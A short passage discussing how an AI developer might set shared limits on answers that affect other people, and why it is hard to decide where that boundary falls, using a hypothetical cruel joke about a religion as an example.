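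A developer could set common limits on answers that affect other people and leave the rest to users. An objection threshold would then apply only to the common limits, so opposed groups would have fewer chances to block each other. The developer would still have to decide which answers affect other people. Almost everyone would agree that a threat to a neighbour does, but some people would say the same of a stranger's private conversation about religion. Allowing objections to such conversations would bring back the conflict that separate models were supposed to avoid.

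Even a sensible boundary is hard to apply, because the model's input often doesn't show how the user will use the answer. A cruel joke about a religion may harm nobody if the user reads it alone and deletes it. If the user posts it under a photograph of a local family, the family has a strong claim to object, but by then the model has already written the joke.
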